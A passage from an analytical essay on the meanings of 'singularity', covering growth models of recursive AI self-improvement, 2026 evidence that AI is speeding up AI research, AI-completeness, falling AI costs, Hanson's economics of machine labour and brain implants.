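If C is constant, L rises in a straight line, which is the familiar steady doubling of computing power per dollar. When machines join the community, C and L both reach infinity in a finite time. For example, suppose C starts at 1, a community of this size doubles computing power per dollar every two years, and each year's budget, at the starting price, would buy machines equivalent to a tenth of that community. C and L then become infinite after 6.9 years. Cutting the budget to a tenth delays this by less than six years, to 12.5 years.

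Solomonoff was much less definite about when the process would begin, and gave date ranges so wide that they would be hard to get wrong. He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. The essay's transcriber estimates from its figures that general human-level AI would arrive between 2022 and 2076.

### When AI does AI research

Current arguments for an explosion mostly concern software, which can improve without new chip factories. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, writes that if it keeps delegating its research to AI, a system may eventually be able to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this point has not been reached and is not inevitable. It also reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to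 2025, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

Whether this would lead to an explosion depends on two numbers. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of the same computers, and let R be research effort. Then

dS/dt = cR^a S^(1−b)

where c is a constant, a is how strongly more research effort speeds up progress, and b is how fast further gains get harder to find. While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in step with S, because better software amounts to more or better researchers. Replacing R with S gives

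dS/dt = cS^(1+a−b)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + a − b. If a is greater than b, each doubling is faster than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| a − b | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | as long as the last | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20 years | 101 years |

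In the top row, the doublings converge on a limit after about 7.7 years. In the bottom row, they keep slowing down forever, even though AI does all the research and improves itself throughout. Recursive self-improvement is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual science-fiction picture, in which AI becomes godlike almost immediately after crossing a threshold. The equation allows this only if the first doubling takes much less than a year or the gap between a and b is much larger.

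Researchers usually report the ratio of a to b, which must be above 1 for an explosion. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated this ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, about 1.4 for computer vision and about 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem, all with wide margins of error. The chess estimate had the best data behind it and was too low for an explosion, but chess programs are a long way from general AI.

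In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson judged a ratio above 1 quite plausible for AI. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If b is 1, that median matches the top row of the table. They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. The range runs from well below 1 to well above it, so we cannot infer much from it about whether an explosion will happen, and small errors in the data could move the median below 1.

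All these estimates could also be beside the point if research depends on something that AI researchers cannot supply. AI companies test ideas by running experiments, which use a great deal of computing power. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is the amount of thinking, K is the computing power available for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose L and K both start at 1, and AI then multiplies the thinking by a thousand. With ρ = −0.4, output rises by a factor of 4.9, and further thinking could never raise it beyond 5.7 times its starting level. With ρ = −0.2, it rises by a factor of about ten, and the limit is 32. Progress would be much faster than today in either case, but it could not keep accelerating without more computing power.

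Eth and Davidson doubted that this ceiling would stop an explosion early on. Better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, and more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them, so K is not really fixed. The counter-argument is that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the largest models keep growing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure ρ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and computing power could easily replace each other, which favours an explosion. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, the two could hardly replace each other at all, which counts heavily against one. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

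### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect growth of this kind. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that AI will improve at a rapidly accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than its creators, and he thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest part, physical limits eventually apply, and performance tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

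He could support the first of these reasons with a well-known study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by the end as it had in the early 1970s, so each researcher was producing a much smaller proportional improvement.

The same figures can also support the other side. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while density doubled about 21 times. In the equation above, a steady growth rate requires R^a and S^b to rise together, so a is about five times b. Ideas about chips were getting harder to find, but the returns to research were still far above the level that an explosion needs. This does not mean that chip progress could have exploded, since chips did not do the research and progress also needed ever more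 expensive factories. Thorstad's first reason is therefore true, but it shows only that b is greater than zero, not that b is greater than a.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger than his point about performance, as Whitfill and Wu's second result suggests. The point about performance depends on the choice of scale, a problem Chalmers noticed. If a thousandfold increase in computing power raises a test score by a fixed number of points, progress is slow as measured by points, but those points may separate a machine that can do research from one that can't. Thorstad could fairly answer that defenders of an explosion can't choose whichever scale makes it look fastest, either.

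The remaining issue is the burden of proof. An explosion requires a to stay above b over many doublings, and Davidson and Houlden themselves assume that the ratio of a to b falls as software approaches its limits. Thorstad was right that in 2024 there was hardly any direct evidence of AI speeding up its own development, though there is some now.

### Evidence from 2026

The most detailed study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

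The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

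For the explosion argument, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. If that is right, AI's help alone was multiplying the rate of progress by about 1.7. But the estimate is partly a judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

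This supports the claim in premise 3 that better AI is better at improving AI, and does so more directly than anything available to Good or Chalmers. It does not yet show that a is greater than b, because the rate of progress could double once and stay there, which would be a great change but not an explosion. METR looked for signs of a slowdown and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

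A new technique found by humans can speed up progress without any feedback from AI, and this may explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, progress in AI capabilities sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR's baseline begins before reasoning models came out in late 2024, so it may include some months of slower progress and make the following year look faster by comparison, though this could hardly account for all of METR's result.

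Evidence from company staff is less reliable. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. This possibility also matters for Chalmers's argument. He mentions that the recursive process might begin with a system below human level. If AI can speed up research while humans still do part of it, the process described in premise 3 could start before premise 1 is true.

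Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, judged from the METR report that the company had already crossed this threshold. Four days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. Cotra also pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That condition is premise 3, so the extrapolation assumes the proportionality thesis and can't be evidence for it.

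OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their progress by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. He released OpenAI's own figures as a first step. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

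*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexities of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

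These figures bear most directly on premise 2. They show that the method behind today's AI can still be extended, and that OpenAI is extending it faster than before. They would support premise 3 only if AI had done much of the work behind the faster decline, which the figures alone cannot show. The new line also covers less than a year, and a single large discovery could produce a steep drop followed by a return to the old rate. The figures also illustrate the problem of scale, since log-perplexity fell by less than a quarter between GPT-3.5 and the model that made discoveries in mathematics, and nobody could have guessed from the scale alone what the later model would be able to do.

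Informed people still disagree about what follows. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, a change of mind described in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Some readers objected that AI was nothing like that useful in their own jobs. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel agreed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back at work. An intelligence explosion could start before AI is good at most jobs, but AI would have to be good at AI research, where learning from experience is probably useful too.

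In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published on 27 November, two researchers estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Epoch AI estimates, put it at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it above 50 percent. Such AI would fall short of Chalmers's superintelligence. It would be at the level described in premise 2, reached by the process in premise 3. Erdil's median date for full automation, which concerns premise 1, is 2040. That is the end of the three decades within which Chalmers, in 2010, would have been surprised to see human-level AI.

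Kokotajlo and Erdil did not think their probabilities of an intelligence explosion were very far apart, and both thought one likely enough that governments should already be planning for it. They disagreed more about 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year, while Erdil expected AI that could beat any game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

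## Cheap AI and AI-complete problems

Some people use "singularity" for the time when AI can do any mental task a human can, for less than the human costs. This requires no intelligence explosion, because the AI need not be smarter than people or able to improve itself. Suppose engineers built a program that could do every kind of office work as well as the people who do it now, rented it out at a dollar an hour, and all AI research stopped the same day. This kind of singularity would have arrived, even though superintelligence might never follow. But a superintelligence that cost a billion dollars a day to run would leave most people's jobs as they were.

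The definition sets one condition on ability and another on price. Computer scientists have tried to define the ability precisely using the concept of an AI-complete problem, and economists have worked out what would follow from the price.

### From NP-complete to AI-complete

The term imitates "NP-complete", a term from the study of how hard problems are for computers. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For example, a computer can quickly check that a finished exam timetable never gives a student two exams at once, though finding such a timetable may be very hard.

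A reduction is a quick procedure that turns every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. For example, exam timetabling reduces to a colouring problem. Each exam becomes a dot, and a line joins two dots if some student takes both exams. The exams fit into five time slots if the dots can be coloured with five colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Each colour stands for a slot, so the colouring gives the timetable. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

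Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist, usually gets the credit for coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used the term in a 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream. He counted daydreaming as another AI-complete problem, meaning that solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others. By 1991 the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, had an entry that gave vision and natural language as examples and described such problems as "just too hard". People still use the term in roughly this way, and according to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, it mostly conveys how difficult a problem is.

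Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to do better by including a human in the model of computation. A program does part of the work and passes the rest to a person as questions. The difficulty of a problem is a pair of quantities, the person's effort and the machine's. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* describes the simplest version, in which the person answers certain kinds of question instantly and correctly. Other versions allow for slow answers, mistakes, and people who try harder when paid.

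One of Shahaf and Amir's examples is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In their model, a machine can pass by forwarding everything to its human helper. For a conversation of 100 sentences, it forwards 100 sentences if the helper remembers what came before, but 5,050 if the helper forgets, because it must resend the conversation so far each time. The model measures how much a task still depends on people, but it does not identify a problem to which all the others reduce. Progress in AI would show up as a fall in the human's share.

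A month later John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, thought the notion worthwhile even though nobody had proved any problem to be AI-complete. He proposed the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true however its terms are interpreted. Nearly all of mathematics can be stated in this logic, so a machine that could always decide validity would be extraordinarily powerful. But Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do so. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied the next day that the problem looked AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as the AI-complete problems. It could be AI-complete only if humans can compute things that no machine can.

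Yampolskiy offered a proof five years later. He starts from a "human oracle", an imaginary function that takes a question as a string of text and answers it if some human mind could. An AI problem is one that the oracle can solve. It is AI-complete if a polynomial-time procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, even if humans can't solve the AI-hard problem itself. A problem is AI-easy if a computer with an oracle for some AI problem could solve it quickly.

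The Turing test is AI-complete under this definition because the judge can ask any problem that humans can solve, with the solution as the expected reply. Yampolskiy then reduces the test to question answering, since a machine could treat each of the judge's remarks as a question. He reduces question answering to understanding speech, since text-to-speech software can read a question aloud. Such a reduction fails for chess because a chessboard can't hold the information in an arbitrary question. He classes programming as AI-hard because it includes tasks that may be beyond any human, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test.

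The proof is short because the judge may ask anything, so the test already includes every other problem. But it has a flaw, because Yampolskiy's oracle combines the abilities of all human minds, whereas a machine in the test has to pass for one person. A partner who could translate Tamil, prove theorems and diagnose rare diseases would soon be recognized as a machine. Yampolskiy also describes an oracle that returns the average human answer. This suits the test better, but a machine that only matched the average could not do the work of a good lawyer or engineer, so it could not do every mental task that a human can.

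### What became of the old examples

Machine translation was a standard example of an AI-complete problem for decades. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that nobody can translate "The box was in the pen" correctly without knowing that a toy box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a fountain pen. A translator needs similar knowledge of everything else that people write about. Stuart Shapiro generalized the point in a 1992 encyclopedia of AI, arguing that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system.

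Language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, now translate such sentences routinely, and many can also describe photographs. They also do well at the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. So either these problems were never AI-complete, or general AI has largely arrived.

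There is good evidence that the everyday versions of these problems were never AI-complete. By 2015 image classifiers made fewer errors than a person on a standard test with a thousand object categories, and within a few years translation programs were good enough for ordinary use. None of these programs could do anything else. Likewise, a five-minute chat covers only a small part of the test in Yampolskiy's proof, which includes every question a human could answer. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tried to reconcile most philosophers' view that passing the Turing test was not enough for intelligence with people's overwhelming sense that a machine that really passed would be intelligent. Both attitudes seemed well founded. Considering how long the test lasts and how good the judge is resolves part of the conflict.

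In the harder cases, by contrast, the programs that handle jokes, ambiguous pronouns and legal contracts well in translation also answer medical questions and write software. Shapiro was right that these abilities would arrive together, but nobody got from one to another by a reduction, as with the exams and the coloured dots. They arrived together because one method, training a very large network on a great deal of data, worked for all of them. Harris (2007), a contributor to McCarthy's mailing list, foresaw this in *AI-completeness* and wrote that accepting a very large neural network as a solution to an AI-complete problem seemed like "cheating".

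Giving machines a wide range of paid work is a better way to find out how much of general AI has arrived. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, does this with 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and video production. The index measures how often a reasonable client would find the machine's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

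That is a very fast rise, but Fable 5.2 still fails on more than half of these projects, all of which humans have done. It has therefore not completely solved any AI-complete problem in Yampolskiy's sense, because if it had, there would be a quick way to convert any task that humans can do into one that it can do. General AI has arrived in the sense that a single system can attempt almost any mental task, but not in the sense the definition requires, which is success at all of them.

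### When the machine becomes cheaper

None of the formal definitions accounts for the price of the work, which an employer wants to know. They treat a human oracle as free to consult, and a polynomial-time procedure may be far too slow to be worth running.

The cost of using AI for tasks it can already do is falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls 13-fold a year. They estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing power. In the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) dates the trend from 2023 and puts the fall at about 47 percent a quarter.

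Suppose a machine can do a task but costs ten times a person's wage for it. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the machine reaches parity with the person after

12 × ln 10 / ln 13 = 10.8 months

A year after that, it costs a thirteenth of the wage. Even a machine that starts out costing a thousand times the wage reaches parity in 32 months. If its cost only halved every two years, as computer prices long did, closing a tenfold gap would take more than six and a half years.

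The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold a year, on a hard mathematics competition, to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. At the slow end, closing the tenfold gap would take nearly two years. The most quoted example is an unusually fast decline. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on an exam in PhD-level science at a cost of 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates that the price fell roughly 725-fold. That is about 80-fold a year, several times the average.

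TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that these figures also do not show what AI users pay on average, because they track a fixed level of performance and most users move on to better models. Total spending has gone up. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

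For an employer, the machine's own price may soon be the smallest part of the cost. Say a freelancer charges $100 for a project, and a machine attempts it for $1 and succeeds 41.3 percent of the time. Somebody has to check the result, which costs $20, and the freelancer does the project from scratch whenever the machine has failed. The average cost is then

1 + 20 + 0.587 × 100 = $79.70

The machine costs a hundredth as much as the freelancer, but the employer saves only about a fifth. A further 13-fold fall in the machine's price would save another 92 cents. At this stage, improving reliability would save much more, since a 90 percent success rate would cut the average cost to $31.

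### Hanson's machine workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson, an economist, models what would happen if machines became both reliable and cheap. He treats the economy as many jobs, each of which makes the others more valuable. If a computer does the accounts well, for example, a good salesman is worth more to the firm. As long as computers do only a few jobs, they complement human workers, and wages rise along with output per person.

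Eventually a machine can do the human's own job and becomes a substitute for the human. No employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages follow the price of computing. If that price halves every two years, wages do too. A day's pay would still buy the same amount of computing, but less and less food and housing.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* counters this kind of argument by pointing out that automation also makes output cheaper, which helps everyone who buys it. That is a fair reply to worries about wages in dollars, but Hanson measures wages in goods, so he has already accounted for cheaper output. The reassurance in his model comes from ownership instead. If humans keep a constant share of all capital, including the machines, their average income rises very fast even as wages collapse. But someone who owns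 nothing could end up with a wage too low to live on.

The growth rate depends mostly on how much of the work machines do. In steady growth, Hanson's equation comes to

growth rate = (a + hn + mc) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology (1 percent a year), n is the growth rate of the human population (1.5 percent), and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (34.7 percent a year in continuous terms, which halves them every two years). The other letters are shares of output: h for human labour, m for computers and machine workers, and k for all other capital, which Hanson sets at 0.5. Together, h and m add up to 0.27, and the table applies the equation to different splits of that 0.27.

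| Machines' part of the work | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 25% | 8.4% | 8.2 years |
| 50% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 75% | 27% | 2.5 years |
| 100% | 45% | 18 months |

The top and bottom rows are Hanson's own cases, before and after the change. Growth speeds up because a rapidly improving technology now does most of the labor, and because the workforce can grow as fast as buyers want, while a human worker takes about twenty years to raise. Copied human minds would have the same effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, about one for every four people.

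Hanson fixes in advance the rate at which computer prices fall, so none of the results in the table come from machines improving themselves. Prices would fall no faster if the economy grew a hundredfold. Sandberg calls this a "linear singularity", in which one kind of growth overtakes another. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, and the effects are much larger. Reducing the human share of output from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible, and the growth rate keeps rising.

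The exact doubling times are not very reliable. If every output share is a fifth larger, and general technology is adjusted to keep present growth the same, the doubling time of 18 months falls to less than six. One also can't simply replace Hanson's rate for computer prices with the 13-fold fall in the cost of AI. Output would then double in under three months once machines do everything, but growth in the first row of the table would be nearly 14 percent a year, which no one has seen. A fall in the cost of passing last year's exam is clearly worth less to the economy than an equal fall in computer prices generally.

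Hanson's machines can do physical work as well as mental work. If AI could do every mental task cheaply but people still had to lay bricks and care for the sick, the economy might be nearer the middle row of the table than the bottom. Wages would also behave differently. Hanson considers a case where humans permanently keep some jobs because customers like to be served by a real person. If those jobs make up a fifth of labour's original share, output doubles in 27 months, and wages rise with it, because the work that only humans can do becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. The same reasoning applies to manual work as long as robots cannot do it. Cheap AI that was purely mental could therefore bring very fast growth without a general collapse in wages, though some workers might have to move from office jobs such as accounting to hands-on jobs such as nursing.

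### Productivity in 2026

Growth in 2026 has been ordinary. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the effects of the AI boom with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. He finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because American firms import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6 percent. These figures cover spending on AI but not what people produce by using it. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

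Other economists mostly agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most firms use AI little or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably comes from causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour worked grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, while total factor productivity grew by 0.07 percent. Total factor productivity is a stricter measure, output per unit of labour and capital combined, and the San Francisco Fed version used here also removes the effect of working the same people and equipment harder.

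In February, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the more hopeful view that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, measured productivity stagnates or dips while firms spend time and money learning to use a new technology, then rises when that investment produces results. The figure of 0.07 percent counts against the harvest phase having begun by early 2026. Because the J-curve allows for a poor start, the figure does not count against the J-curve itself, but it cannot be evidence that a harvest phase is coming either.

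Furman sees firms at every stage of the curve. In an interview with a Chinese business news service (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"), he said that some firms had become less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use AI and had not yet seen results. Most firms had not adopted it on any scale, and perhaps 10 percent had learned to use it and gained a great deal. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The same article quotes the economist Ilian Mihov as saying that hospitals now want more radiologists, although AI was supposed to make them redundant, because a radiologist with AI gets through many more scans. In Hanson's terms, AI is still a complement to radiologists' labor.

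Furman's forecast is modest even though he has a very high opinion of what AI can do. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of thirty-five when he ran it. A simple calculation shows how both views can be right. Going from thirty-five people to ten saves 71 percent of the labour. If firms with a tenth of all workers saved that much on a tenth of their work, and nobody else saved anything, the whole economy would save about 0.7 percent of its labour. That would be hard to see in national statistics, which move by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

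The delay is also normal for a technology with many uses. According to Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, abilities usually improve and costs fall first, then firms invest and adopt, and only after that does productivity rise measurably. AI has plainly gone through the first stage and is some way into the second. If a machine completes two freelance projects in five, somebody still has to check all five. An office that does nine-tenths of its work instantly can become at most ten times as productive, because people still have to do the remaining tenth.

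The ordinary growth of 2026 is therefore consistent with Hanson's model but doesn't support it. According to the table, an economy where machines did a quarter of the work would grow by more than 8 percent a year, so if the model is roughly right, machines do much less than that now. One of his forecasts has already failed. In the same paper, he cited a projection from past growth modes that put the median date for a switch to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025.

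Under his model, the middle of the change could still be short. He ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than machines, and assumes that this advantage is three times as large for a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as for one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year during the change, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years.

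## Posthuman modification

Some writers use "singularity" for the time when humans turn themselves into posthumans, a different kind of being. An intelligence explosion or cheap AI, by contrast, would change machines and could leave human bodies and brains as they are.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity greatly exceeding the most any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three general capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and enjoying life and responding well to other people. A person who stayed healthy for 500 years would therefore be a posthuman even with an ordinary mind, but writers who speak of a singularity are nearly always thinking of changes to the mind. Bostrom uses "transhuman"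 for moderately enhanced people, whose capacities lie between ours and a posthuman's.

Cultural theorists use "posthumanism" in a different sense. N. Katherine Hayles, in her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman*, criticised the idea of the human as a self-contained rational individual whose mind could do without a body. Her criticism concerns people as they are now and requires no new technology. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!"*, uses "technological posthumanism" for the view that AI will replace humans as the carrier of evolution, and reserves "transhumanism" for the wish to improve humans themselves.

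In an early attempt to sort out the meanings of "singularity", Sandberg used the name "Transcension" for the version in which people change, by augmentation or uploading, into something completely different and unknowable. He thought it the most dangerous of the versions he distinguished because it is so overwhelming. Discussions of it tend to stop at the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God. People who come to see it as destiny may also feel helpless. Krüger concludes that the singularity is more a cultural idea than a technological one, but he explicitly leaves feasibility aside, and a resemblance to religious hopes is not evidence for or against it. Bostrom's essay also leaves aside feasibility, which depends on the method, and argues only that becoming posthuman could be very good for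 us.

### Working with computers and merging with them

Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence through drugs, genetic changes, implants or close work with computers. Vinge, who was most interested in the use of computers, expected it to be easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He thought improving a working mind should be simpler than first working out what humans are and then building a machine with all the same qualities.

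This argument has held up poorly. Engineers built today's AI by training very large networks on human writing, and the networks acquired many human abilities without anyone understanding how either the brain or the network produces them. Improving a living brain still requires much of that understanding, and researchers can't discard failed attempts as they can with networks.

Vinge's practical suggestions were modest, and several came true. He wanted computers usable away from a desk, and he thought the Internet was already becoming a combined human and machine tool. He also proposed letting human-computer teams play in chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played the first well-known such match in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat the best programs playing alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. Furman's ten people who could do the work of thirty-five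 with the help of AI are amplified in Vinge's sense, but the chess example suggests that such a partnership may last only while the human contributes something the machine lacks.

Kurzweil expects a much closer union of humans and machines. He predicts that during the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers outside the body, and that the non-biological part will then do more and more of the thinking. He now dates the merger to 2045, but according to Krüger, his 1999 book predicted that humans and machines would have merged by 2099.

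Nobody has built such robots. Surgeons have implanted small arrays of electrodes in people, mostly to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford described a woman with the paralysing disease ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. Electrodes in her brain picked up her attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into text at 62 words a minute, with nearly a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to 2.5 percent for a man with the same disease, who conversed at his own pace of about 32 words a minute. Ordinary English conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported that year that its first patient could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse.

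These results are valuable for people who could not otherwise communicate, but the users were still slower than healthy people who can speak and use their hands. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives reasons to expect implants to offer healthy people little benefit. According to *SRG 4*, a summary written for an online reading group, he thinks that implants carry substantial health risks, that our eyes, ears and hands are hard to compete with, and that the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, supports the last point. It estimates that people typing, talking or playing video games all make choices at roughly 10 bits per second, although their senses take in vastly more. If thinking sets that limit, a faster connection out of the brain won't raise it.

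Kurzweil could answer that he wants to add more neocortex, and that a wider channel is only a means to this. That is a fair answer, but the added neocortex and the brain would still have to interpret each other's signals. Bostrom also argues that one brain could not simply download from another, because brains have no standard format for representing concepts. The speech implants suggest that software can learn one person's code for moving the lips and tongue. Learning the code for an abstract thought, and writing a new thought back in that code, would be far harder.

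### Choosing embryos

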